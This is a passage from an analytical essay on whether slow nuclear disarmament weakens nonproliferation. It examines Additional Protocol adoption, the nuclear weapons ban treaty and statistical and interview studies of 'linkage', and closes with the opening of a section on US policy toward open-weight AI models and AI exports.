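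Some Arab states refuse stricter inspections because Israel remains outside the treaty, but others have accepted them anyway. Jordan and Kuwait had additional protocols in force by 2010, and Bahrain, Iraq, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates have followed.

Syria used to make the same argument as Egypt while hiding a reactor that Israeli aircraft destroyed in 2007. In August 2026, under a new government, it let the head of the IAEA visit the site. Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the agency's board closed the case on 9 September. Israel had still not joined the treaty, so something else must have led Syria to cooperate.

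### Counting the refusals

Most states have accepted the protocol. The totals below include the five nuclear-weapon states and, from 2014, India. The last column excludes those six.

| Date | Protocols in force | In non-nuclear-weapon states party to the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | 100 | 95 |
| February 2012 | 115 | 110 |
| December 2024 | 143 | 137 |
| June 2026 | 146 | 140 |

The 2010 and 2012 figures come from Hibbs, and the 2024 figure comes from the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). The latest figure adds Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia, which the EU congratulated in June 2026. At the end of 2024, 47 states had ordinary safeguards but no protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

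Few of the remaining states have much for inspectors to examine, but those few are important. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela had not signed a protocol by the end of 2024. Belarus, which now runs a nuclear power station, signed one in 2005 but has never brought it into force.

Iran signed the protocol in 2003, after the IAEA confirmed that it had concealed nuclear activities since 1985. It applied the protocol for a few years, stopped, resumed in January 2016 and stopped again in February 2021. By September 2026 the agency had carried out no inspections in Iran for more than six months, not even those required by ordinary safeguards, according to its director general, Rafael Grossi, in Infobae's *Grossi insta a la comunidad internacional a reafirmar su compromiso* (2026). War and the dispute over Iran's enrichment programme explain its refusal of inspections far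 better than Article VI does.

The number of non-nuclear states with an Additional Protocol rose from 95 to 140 during years when the nuclear powers broke several disarmament promises and let their last limits on arsenals expire. This counts against the strong claim that unfairness stops non-nuclear states from accepting new duties. Mexico, whose ambassador had first proposed Article VI, brought its protocol into force in 2011. Four of the six members of the New Agenda Coalition, the group that presses hardest for disarmament, now have protocols: Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. All six complain about disarmament, so the complaint alone cannot explain why the other two, Brazil and Egypt, refuse.

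However, the total counts Chad and Brazil equally. Most of the protocols that entered into force between 2010 and 2012 were in countries without significant nuclear activities, where the new duty is largely paperwork that foreign donors help with. States may also have joined more slowly than they would have under a fairer treaty. Hibbs knew the numbers were rising but still warned the nuclear powers that most states without a protocol would judge it by the promises on disarmament and peaceful technology.

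The larger loss may be the compulsory rule that the 2010 conference rejected. Without it, inspectors have the least authority in some of the countries where they most need it, and a government can sign a protocol, apply it for a while and stop, as Iran did twice. The double-standard charge helped to prevent the rule because it gave states with secrets to protect an argument that other states could support.

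## The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Brazil and Egypt could refuse stricter inspections, but refusing did not limit anyone's nuclear weapons. After 2010, a much larger group of non-nuclear states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the ban treaty, which forbids nuclear weapons to every state that joins.

### From Oslo to the 2017 vote

In the final document of the 2010 review conference, the NPT's parties expressed "deep concern" at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway took up the phrase and invited governments to Oslo in March 2013 to hear doctors, scientists and relief workers describe what a nuclear detonation would do. Mexico held a second conference in February 2014 and Austria a third that December. Attendance grew from 127 governments at the first to 158 at the third.

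These conferences moved the discussion to the harm nuclear weapons cause, a subject on which non-nuclear states could speak with as much authority as anyone. The countries that own warheads know the most about warhead numbers and decide what happens to them, but fallout crosses borders, and the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that relief agencies could not cope with the casualties. The five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from the first two conferences, and of the five, only the United States and Britain sent official delegations to the third.

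Austria pledged in Vienna to help "fill the legal gap", since treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons but none banned nuclear weapons worldwide. More than 120 governments endorsed the pledge. After the 2015 NPT review conference failed, supporters of a ban took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote and none has a veto. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations.

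The negotiations took only about four weeks. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear bombs, was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they would never join. The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

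Frustration with Article VI was a major cause of the treaty. Gibbons, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*, say that the injustices of the nuclear order partly motivated it. Humanitarian concern was also sincere, but it does not explain the treaty's timing, because governments had known since 1945 what nuclear weapons do to cities. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which were among the treaty's leading supporters, have no nuclear power stations, no naval reactors and no wish for a bomb, so they lacked the other motives that make India's and Brazil's complaints hard to interpret. If the five nuclear-weapon states had been visibly moving toward eliminating their arsenals, these governments would have had little reason to want a second treaty.

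### One rule for every party

Parties to the ban treaty may not develop, test, make, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They may not help or encourage anyone else to do so, or let another country station nuclear weapons on their territory. Unlike under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state's duties do not depend on whether it tested a device before 1967.

| | NPT | Ban treaty |
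|---|---|---|
| Who may have nuclear weapons | Five states | Nobody |
| Duty to disarm | Negotiate in good faith, with no deadline | Destroy all weapons within a fixed period |
| Hosting an ally's weapons | Disputed | Forbidden |
| Amendment | A majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states | Two-thirds of the parties |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and longer if the state is at war |

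A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons before joining the treaty, or it can join first, take them out of service immediately and destroy them under an agreed plan. In 2022 the parties set a ten-year limit for the second route. The treaty requires international verification but does not specify who would do it, as the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* points out. This is a serious omission for any country thinking of giving up its arsenal while a rival promises to do the same.

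The ban treaty also has a cut-off date, but this one works against nuclear-armed states. A state that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017 must accept safeguards strong enough to show that it has no undeclared nuclear material. Other parties need only accept ordinary safeguards and keep any stricter arrangements they already had. Brazil could therefore ratify the ban treaty without accepting an Additional Protocol. Critics of the treaty consider this a missed opportunity, but its drafters would have had trouble persuading non-nuclear states to accept new burdens in a treaty about other countries' weapons.

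### Who has joined

By December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). Tonga joined and Gabon signed that year. Together the 101 states make up just over half of those eligible to join, but the 75 parties are 47 fewer than the states that voted for the text in 2017.

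The *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the pro-treaty group Norwegian People's Aid, counts 44 states as opposed to the treaty, 33 of them in Europe. The opponents include the nine nuclear-armed states and 31 of the 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Support is broadest in Africa, where all 54 states have joined the treaty, signed it or voted for it at the United Nations.

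Some of the strongest critics of the nuclear powers are not parties to the ban treaty. The Marshall Islands, which took all nine nuclear-armed states to court in 2014, has not signed it. Of the six members of the New Agenda Coalition, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa are full parties, Brazil has signed but not ratified, and Egypt votes for the treaty but has not signed it. Only the four full parties in the coalition have also accepted the stricter inspections of an Additional Protocol, so in this small group, joining the ban treaty does not seem to be a way of withdrawing from nonproliferation.

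### Does the ban carry out Article VI?

Supporters say the treaty is one of the "effective measures" that Article VI of the NPT requires states to negotiate. Because that duty falls on every party to the NPT, even a small state without nuclear weapons can reasonably say it has now acted on it. Opponents reply that a measure is effective only if it gets rid of weapons, and that no country with nuclear weapons took part.

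The supporters' second argument is that once enough countries treat nuclear weapons as illegitimate, the stigma will make it harder for the remaining owners to raise money for them, base them abroad or defend them to voters. Supporters usually cite the treaty banning landmines, which influenced the conduct of some countries that never joined. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave that treaty because they feared Russia. Stigma evidently weakens when a government thinks a weapon might save it from invasion, and governments have long valued nuclear weapons for that purpose.

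Opponents also say the treaty is divisive and could undermine the NPT, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. A government might put its effort into the newer treaty and neglect the one with inspectors. Another objection is that public pressure works mainly on democracies. Campaigners can try to persuade Dutch voters to support removing American bombs from the Netherlands, but they have no comparable way to influence North Korea. A campaign that succeeded only in the West could weaken Western countries without making their rivals disarm.

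### What has happened since 2017

No state has left the NPT since the vote, so fears that the ban would draw countries away from it have not come true. This is unsurprising, since a state can belong to both treaties. The only state to have left the NPT is North Korea, in 2003. At the end of 2025 only India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Sudan were outside it, by Norwegian People's Aid's count, and Iran's foreign minister said in November 2026 that his country was still a member. Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet presided over the NPT's failed conference in May 2026 and spoke at the ban treaty's first review conference six months later. Participants there affirmed that the two treaties complement each other, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

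The charge that the ban treaty divided the NPT's parties is harder to test, because they were already divided. They had failed to agree in 2005, when few governments were seriously considering a ban, and the later failures were mainly due to regional conflicts. In 2026 the fourth revised draft still mentioned the ban treaty, although the section on disarmament had changed more than any other since the first draft, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The ban may have given some governments less reason to fight for an NPT document, but the document's weakness also gave them less reason to fight for it.

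As far as the public record shows, no nuclear-armed state has changed its arsenal or doctrine because of the ban. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the number of warheads available for use has risen every year since 2017, from 9,272 to 9,745 at the start of 2026. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all enlarged their arsenals in 2025, and France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its own for the first time in decades. The ban has not visibly slowed this growth, though it did not cause it either. Rivalry among the major powers has more to do with it.

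The allies of the nuclear powers have, if anything, moved away from the treaty. The Philippines and Thailand, both American allies, have joined, but neither counts as an umbrella state in the survey. Some umbrella states observed the treaty's first two meetings, but none of the 31 that oppose it attended the third, in March 2025. Sweden voted for the text in 2017, then joined NATO and now votes against the treaty. Germany attended the first two meetings but told the NPT conference in 2026 that it must concentrate on strengthening deterrence and defence, in a statement quoted by IALANA (2026), a lawyers' group that opposes nuclear weapons.

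Gibbons and Herzog trace this split largely to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Governments that already favoured disarmament saw a nuclear-armed state using its arsenal to shield a conventional war and concluded that nuclear weapons should be abolished, while governments that felt threatened noticed that Russia had attacked a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. They also cite Espen Mathy's finding that pressure from neighbours encourages states to join the ban only where they do not think joining would weaken their security. This suggests that the states that join the treaty will continue to be mainly those with little to give up.

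### The first review conference

The ban treaty's parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The NPT's parties had failed to agree on anything of substance in the same city in May, but they needed the agreement of the nuclear powers, while all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the ban treaty's conference. Forty-six countries attended as observers, though Japan and the members of NATO did not.

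The parties' declaration challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The parties also asked the nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of their weapons when introducing AI into command and warning systems. Their most practical decision was to create a UN-managed programme that will match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations willing to help. They postponed a trust fund for this work and set up a committee to continue discussing the fund.

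Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had influenced two nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear-test veterans, and France had expanded compensation for people harmed by its tests. The timing gives her claim some support, but test victims had been pressing both governments for many years. Neither measure affects either country's nuclear weapons.

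In the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but told the delegates that it had not put "adequate pressure" on the nuclear-weapon states and was not, by itself, an adequate response to nuclear dangers. She urged them to press Washington, Moscow and Beijing directly for limits on their arsenals. Such limits would again require the cooperation of countries that had not joined the treaty.

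### Building a second agreement

States that dislike an unequal agreement but have little leverage inside it can negotiate a second one, as the ban treaty shows. Within the NPT, any nuclear power can block the non-nuclear states, and leaving would hurt them. But they could remain members and negotiate the ban treaty in a forum that decides by majority vote. There they could write the same rule for all states, because they did not need the consent of those that benefited from the inequality.

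This approach is weak because a treaty binds only the states that join it. The General Assembly's rules allowed 122 countries to adopt a ban over the objections of the nuclear powers, but could not make those powers obey it. The parties mostly promised one another to go without weapons they had already renounced under the NPT. The new treaty sets the same rules for all its parties, but the division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them has not changed.

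Under the definition used here, setting up a rival institution can be a legitimacy cost if it involves a loss of cooperation. The ban treaty is more clearly linked to perceived unfairness than India's bomb or Brazil's refusal of inspections, but it involves a much smaller loss of cooperation. Its parties still accept IAEA safeguards, and it adds a second promise not to build nuclear weapons, with a longer notice period for leaving than the NPT's. It rivals the NPT mainly in its account of what disarmament requires. A new institution would compete more seriously if it offered members something they now get from the old one, such as technology or money, as China's new AI organisation might.

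The nuclear powers have nevertheless made some effort to resist the ban. Gibbons and Herzog describe American pressure on allies not to join. In October 2020, when the treaty was close to the 50 ratifications it needed, the Trump administration wrote to countries that had ratified it, called their decision a strategic error and urged them to reverse it. Washington presumably feared that the treaty would make it harder for allies to host American weapons or take part in nuclear planning. The allies have stayed out so far, but that could still happen if a future government in one of them joins.

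## Tests of whether slow disarmament weakens nonproliferation

India's bomb, Brazil's refusal of inspections and the ban treaty all had several causes, so it is hard to say how much slow disarmament contributed to any of them. Some researchers have asked more generally whether other states would have done more to stop nuclear weapons spreading if the nuclear powers had disarmed faster. This can't be tested directly, so they have relied on comparisons between years, interviews with officials, surveys of voters and a good deal of argument.

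Specialists call the supposed connection between disarmament and nonproliferation "linkage". Christopher Ford, who thinks the fairness critique is overrated, calls it the "credibility thesis" and breaks it into two assumptions in *Nuclear Disarmament, Nonproliferation, and the “Credibility Thesis”* (2009). The first is that the nuclear powers, above all the United States, are not credible when they promise to disarm. The second is that if they became credible, they would get much more help against countries such as Iran and North Korea. Ford doubts both, but only the second is a causal claim, and it could be false even if the nuclear powers have behaved badly.

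### How a link could work

In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf tried to collect every argument for and against linkage. He sorted them into five groups: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. The table gives an example from each group, some from Knopf and some from elsewhere in the debate.

| Source of a link | Why slow disarmament might matter | Why it might not |
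|---|---|---|
| Security | India cited China's bomb as a reason for its own | Many states worry about a neighbour, not about the five nuclear powers |
| Institutions | States hold back new concessions until the five honour old ones | States gain from nonproliferation whatever the five do |
| Norms | Large arsenals suggest that a great power needs the bomb | Most governments have rejected the bomb while the five kept theirs |
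| Domestic politics | Opponents of inspections gain an argument | A navy or a ruling party may have its own reasons to refuse |
| Psychology | Unfair treatment makes leaders angry | Angry leaders may still follow their interests |

Knopf also separates direct links from indirect ones. In a direct link, a nuclear power's weapons or policies lead another country to seek a bomb. In an indirect link, countries that don't want a bomb resent the unkept promise to disarm and become less willing to enforce the rules, which leaves fewer obstacles for a state that wants a bomb for its own reasons.

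In the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a summary of his article, Knopf says the most potent argument for linkage combines norms and psychology. The argument starts from the added-duty complaint. Psychological research finds that people react strongly to unfair treatment. In laboratory bargaining games, they often reject a small share of the money even though refusing leaves them with nothing. A government might similarly withhold help from the NPT even though it would be worse off if more countries got the bomb. The comparison may not hold, however, because a foreign ministry has months to decide and far more to lose than a laboratory volunteer.

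Knopf concludes that a stronger commitment to disarmament would help nonproliferation, though the effect would probably be modest. He compares arguments and does not estimate an effect. He says each side can show that the other's argument fails in some cases, so there must be a link in at least some cases, and its strength will vary. That follows, but a link in a few cases could be very small on average, and disarmament could harm nonproliferation in other cases. "Modest" is his judgement of the balance, and an informed reader could reasonably judge the effect to be nearly zero.

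### Counting bombs, exports and votes

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, ran what he called the first systematic test. He reasoned that if large arsenals encourage proliferation, more countries should have started weapons programmes in the years when the American stockpile was large. He compared the stockpile's size each year with five kinds of behaviour by other states, allowing for influences such as wealth, industry and military rivalries. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2013) reproduces a full 2012 draft of his study.

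| Behaviour | Data | Link with the size of the American arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a nuclear weapon | 5,317 observations, 1945–2000 | None found |
| Pursuing one | 5,665 observations, 1945–2000 | None found |
| Acquiring one | 7,239 observations, 1945–2000 | None found |
| Giving another state sensitive nuclear help | 65,263 observations, 1951–2000 | None found |
| Voting for nonproliferation measures in the UN Security Council | 375 votes on 25 resolutions, 1945–2010 | None found |

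Each observation in the first three rows is one country in one year, and each observation in the fourth is a pair of countries, a possible supplier and a possible recipient, in one year. In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, Kroenig (2016) extended the arsenal data to 2011 and reached the same conclusion.

A few results in the draft were statistically significant, and all of them went against linkage. American allies were more likely to explore building a bomb when the United States was cutting its arsenal. Countries outside its alliances were slightly more likely to explore building one when the US arsenal was small, though this result disappeared under other measures. After 1968, states were less likely to share sensitive technology when the US arsenal was large. Kroenig ran dozens of tests, so a few such results could easily be due to chance.

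The large number of observations makes the test look more powerful than it is. The American arsenal has only one size each year for all countries in the data, so the 5,317 observations on exploring a bomb contain at most 56 different arsenal sizes. Many other things changed over the same years. The decisions of most interest were also rare. Kroenig found only four cases of a formal American ally starting to pursue nuclear weapons (France, South Korea, Argentina and Brazil) and two of an ally acquiring them. He said that he had found no evidence of a link but could not rule one out.

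The size of the arsenal is also a poor measure of the complaint, which Knopf says is mainly about signs that the nuclear powers mean to keep their weapons indefinitely. Those signs can remain while an arsenal shrinks. In 2005, for example, the American stockpile was well below its peak, but the United States resisted being judged by the promises it had made in 2000. In Kroenig's data, a non-nuclear state angry about those promises would look like a state unmoved by smaller arsenals.

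*Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* (*Strategic Studies Quarterly*, 2017) also faults the test, but for leaving out where American conventional forces are stationed. Other states are more likely to fight those forces than to face a nuclear attack, and so are more likely to fear them. This is a fair point about why states want the bomb, but it doesn't help the case for linkage, because a government that fears American aircraft has little reason to feel safer when the United States retires some warheads.

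The Security Council votes come closest to measuring the indirect link, since sanctions on a country that breaks the rules depend on those votes. Kroenig found that NPT members were more likely than non-members to vote yes, but that the American arsenal made no difference. However, sponsors usually bargain over a resolution before the vote and may drop one that would fail, so the final vote would not show whether resentment had weakened a sanctions resolution or kept it off the agenda.

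Kroenig also gives an example of enforcement outside the Council. In 2012 the United States asked South Korea to join an embargo on Iranian oil, which supplied 9.4 per cent of South Korea's needs. He thinks Seoul would have weighed the danger of an Iranian bomb, the damage to its economy and its relations with Washington, and that the number of American warheads was unlikely to matter. His argument is persuasive about South Korea, which relies on American protection, but less informative about Brazil or Egypt.

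### Disarmament and nervous allies

Some critics think disarmament could cause proliferation. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, told the House Armed Services Committee that the American arsenal was the most powerful nonproliferation tool the country had. Iran and North Korea were relatively poor, he said, but for most of the nuclear age the main risk had come from rich, advanced countries that could easily have built a bomb. He said the United States had persuaded those richer countries to rely on its weapons instead.

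At the same hearing, Kori Schake of the Hoover Institution said that most of the 30 or so countries able to run a weapons programme were close American allies that had chosen not to. She also worried that a proposed cut in American deployed weapons to about 300 might tempt other countries to match or overtake the United States for the prestige. China then had around 250 weapons.

Statistical evidence supports part of this argument. *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Gartzke and Kroenig 2014) reports a study by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, which found that countries with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. But this finding is about guarantees, not the size of arsenals. A research project led by Knopf found that allies judge such guarantees mainly by their relationship with Washington,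 the extent of defence cooperation and whether Washington consults them. They tend not to focus on the number of American warheads.

If Knopf is right, the United States could make further cuts without alarming its allies, provided it talked to them first. Kroenig's finding that allies explored building a bomb during periods of cuts is a reason for some doubt, but it might reflect something else that happened in those years, such as doubts about whether American troops would stay. The reverse link, like linkage itself, probably depends more on what others think a government intends than on the size of its stockpile.

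### Obama's disarmament push

President Barack Obama's disarmament policy was a rough test of the credibility thesis. In Prague in April 2009, Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, and a year later he signed New START. In *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, Ford (2010) looked for the resulting nonproliferation benefits that autumn and found very few.

The 2010 review conference had agreed on a final document, and Ford allowed that Obama's emphasis on disarmament might have helped. But the document's provisions on preventing proliferation hardly went beyond those from 2000, and it left out the crisis over Iran. Ford welcomed the Security Council's new sanctions on Iran but attributed them to Iran's own conduct, including a secret enrichment plant near Qom and its rejection of a deal on reactor fuel. He also doubted that talk of abolition had won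 over Russia and China, since neither seemed to want it. Meanwhile, Syria was still obstructing inspectors, and North Korea had carried out a second nuclear test.

Rademaker repeated the argument in 2012, three and a half years into Obama's presidency. He said he could point to plenty of instances of Washington getting less cooperation than before.

These observations are evidence against any promise of quick results, but the test was weak, as Ford's own essay shows. He was reassured by how little Obama had changed. The administration was modernising its weapons laboratories, keeping nuclear bombs in Europe and refusing to set a timetable for disarmament or pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The Senate had not ratified the test-ban treaty. Non-nuclear states had asked for several of the steps the United States had not taken, so their lack of enthusiasm may only show that speeches and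 a modest treaty were not enough.

Ford anticipated this reply and called it unfalsifiable. As long as any warheads remain, someone can blame every disappointment on the failure to reach zero. He recalled senior diplomats from Brazil and South Africa telling him that earlier cuts had not brought cooperation because the nuclear powers had made them for the wrong reasons. If a government can always object to the motive for a cut, it never has to cooperate in return.

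He is right about the extreme version of the thesis, but supporters can state it in a form that evidence could disprove. They could name a step in advance, such as American ratification of the test-ban treaty, and predict how non-nuclear states would respond within a few years, such as by accepting the Additional Protocol as a condition of nuclear trade. If the United States took the step and those states did not respond, that would be good evidence against the thesis. Knopf proposes the thirteen steps of 2000 as an agreed list, and considers ratification an especially strong signal. This test has not been run, because the United States has never ratified the treaty.

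The longer record doesn't settle the matter either. Ford points out that proliferation problems grew worse over two decades while the superpowers' arsenals shrank. In *Making Sense of the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, Scheinman (2020) finds evidence for both sides in the same period. Iran and North Korea accelerated their secret programmes, and India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. But South Africa dismantled its bombs, three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons they had inherited, and governments agreed on the Additional Protocol and tighter export controls. The end of the Cold War helped to cause both the arms cuts and several of these successes, so their timing is weak evidence of whether the cuts themselves affected proliferation.

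### What officials said and what voters thought

Asking governments directly might reveal motives that statistics miss. *Are New Nuclear Bargains Attainable?* (Choubey 2008) draws on extensive interviews with foreign ministry officials from sixteen non-nuclear-weapon states, including American allies inside and outside NATO, leading countries of the global south and members of the Non-Aligned Movement.

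Deepti Choubey, then at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, found that American officials misunderstood how foreign officials saw steps such as ratifying the test-ban treaty. The Americans hoped such a step would win support for new nonproliferation measures. The foreign officials thought it had already been promised, and they would not consider new commitments until the nuclear powers had kept their earlier ones.

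The Carnegie Endowment's *Are New Nuclear Bargains Attainable?* (2008) records how diplomats responded when Choubey presented her findings. Achilles Zaluar of Brazil said that the nuclear powers must carry out the thirteen steps and that the United States must ratify the test-ban treaty. Peter Sawczak of Australia backed Choubey's pragmatic approach and stressed trust between regions and respect for different views of what is threatening. A French diplomat objected to the word "bargain", saying that disarmament was in the nuclear powers' security interest. If so, they should not expect concessions in return for disarming.

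Her interviews help explain why Obama's early steps brought so little in return. A government that sees a concession as overdue won't feel much obligation to reward it. Ford could cite the same finding as proof that such concessions will never be rewarded, since the nuclear powers will always have some older promise left to keep.

The interviews record what officials said they would do, and these officials had an interest in making American inaction sound harmful. They also came from foreign ministries, which are usually the part of government most concerned with Article VI. In Brazil, the armed forces opposed the Additional Protocol more strongly than the foreign ministry did. Choubey also urged non-nuclear governments to resolve contradictions in their policies, particularly over how useful NATO members considered American nuclear protection. Sixteen countries are enough to establish that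 the grievance extends well beyond states that want a bomb, but we can't determine from her interviews how many of the sixteen would have accepted new duties if the nuclear powers had kept their word.

Experiments can isolate a cause more cleanly, but they usually study a different group of people. In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin (2024) tested how Americans react when a foreign government answers US criticism by pointing to US misconduct. They surveyed members of the American public and varied the reply that respondents read. The countercharge reduced support for the US position and for punishing the other country. The effect was stronger when the reply cited similar and recent misconduct, and US government rebuttals often failed to reverse it.

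This survey is good evidence that a charge of hypocrisy can change Americans' minds. It suggests that the charge might make voters less willing to support sanctions against a country that builds a bomb, though they might be less receptive to it if that country's nuclear programme frightened them. The survey doesn't show that a foreign government would refuse inspectors. It also can't test Martha Finnemore's argument that a dominant power can survive some hypocrisy, because that argument is about how other governments react.

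### A treaty that suits the great powers

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the spread of nuclear restraint without relying much on fairness. The reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) summarise their theory as one of superpower collusion. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries, including their own allies, from getting the bomb, so they worked together to share the burden of enforcing the rules and to keep either from exploiting the other's restraint. A smaller country could then give up nuclear weapons because it expected the great powers to stop its rivals from getting them.

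If this account is right, the treaty should weaken when the great powers stop cooperating, even if they are disarming, and survive slow disarmament as long as they cooperate. The 1985 review conference fits this account because it succeeded when arsenals were near their peak. The failed conference of 2026 is harder to interpret. The United States, Russia and China were quarrelling and the last limits on American and Russian weapons had expired, so both explanations predict trouble.

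The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, disputes Coe and Vaynman's account of why the superpowers cooperated. They trace the collusion to France's policies in NATO and the split between China and the Soviet Union. Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears of a West German bomb and to the rough equality of the superpowers' arsenals, which made both want a stable Europe. He still doesn't treat fairness as an important part of their decision.

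But fairness still matters to the theory. Hal Brands, another reviewer, notes that in Coe and Vaynman's argument collusion works only if most states comply voluntarily. The great powers can pressure a handful of countries at a time, but could hardly pressure a hundred. If grievance over an unkept promise reduced voluntary compliance, enforcement would become harder for the great powers, possibly for a long time before any extra country built a bomb.

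*The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) is much more hostile to the nuclear powers but reaches a similar view of the treaty. It argues that an institution founded on universal ideals gradually came to serve the strongest states. In 1995 the non-nuclear states could have threatened to give up on nonproliferation unless the five nuclear powers began serious disarmament, but they made the treaty permanent instead. The essay partly blames Western think tanks and institutes, which depended on governments and foundations that supported the existing order. But the non-nuclear states' wish to keep their neighbours bound by the treaty is enough to explain their choice.

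Countries that don't want the bomb are more likely to join the NPT, so simply comparing members with non-members would exaggerate the treaty's effect. Another statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each country was to make treaty commitments in general. It still found that countries that ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This suggests that unequal rules can restrain states even when the stronger side is slow to do its part, though the study didn't compare the NPT with a fairer treaty.

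### Costs that the number of bombs would not show

Adam Scheinman, a former American nonproliferation envoy, notes that nine countries have nuclear weapons now, the same number as thirty years earlier. This is a success, but it provides little evidence about whether slow disarmament weakens nonproliferation. Most countries never had both the ability and the wish to build a bomb, and those that did usually had a dangerous neighbour. So the total might stay at nine for decades even if goodwill towards the treaty fell sharply.

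Scheinman looks instead at proposals to strengthen the rules. He thinks it is easier to show that the dispute over disarmament has harmed nonproliferation than to show that arms control has helped it, because non-nuclear states withhold support for new measures to gain leverage. His examples are making the Additional Protocol a legal standard, discouraging states from abusing the right to withdraw, and limiting the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Governments have argued over these ideas for years without adopting them.

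Such a failure may leave inspectors with less authority when a country next starts a secret programme, or make it easier for a country caught cheating to leave the treaty. The harm would appear years later, if at all, and people would then blame the country that cheated. Kroenig's five outcomes do not include any of these measures. He accepts that there may be a subtler effect on diplomacy, but questions how much "frosty receptions" for American diplomats would matter. However, a blocked inspection rule is more serious than that.

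Scheinman's evidence is the best available that slow disarmament weakens nonproliferation, though it is only a diplomat's observation of what states say when they refuse. His account of the dispute over enrichment also includes reasons other than disarmament. Arab governments are unlikely to accept limits while Iran has the technology. South Korea, which has one of the world's largest nuclear power industries, resents that the United States gave Japan advance permission in the 1980s to reprocess spent fuel but will not do the same for Seoul.

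The nuclear powers might try to reduce resentment by sharing more peaceful technology, which the treaty also promises, but this can make it easier for recipients to abandon restraint. Gartzke and Kroenig report research by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, who found that countries receiving certain kinds of IAEA technical help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, particularly when the help concerned making or processing nuclear fuel.

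## United States policy on open-weight models and on foreign AI

Most complaints about a nuclear double standard arose because the nuclear powers asked other countries to forgo nuclear weapons. The United States does not appear to have asked governments in general to forgo frontier AI. It encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, keeps its best chips from China and some other countries, and presses third countries to help enforce those limits. Chinese state media still accuse Washington of a double standard, but on narrower grounds.

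### Support for American open models

The main statement of policy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. American officials often use the two terms interchangeably, although a fully open-source release would include more than the weights, such as the training code. The plan calls for "leading open models founded on American values" (quoted in FedScoop, 2025). The White House reasoned that open models could become global standards in parts of business and academic research, which would give them "geostrategic value". It seems to hope that companies and universities abroad will build on American models and keep relying on American technology.

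Trump's AI plan let developers decide whether to publish their models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) still called the plan's support for open-sourcing unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

The Commerce Department also has a programme to export packages of American AI products. According to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Calls AI Wizards to Export American Brainpower Globally*, the owner of any model in a package must be at least 51 per cent American-owned and free of control by a "country of concern", with a separate rule for open-weight models. Washington is therefore encouraging other countries to use more AI, provided it is American. A country that buys such a package can still try to build its own frontier model, though it may have less reason to.

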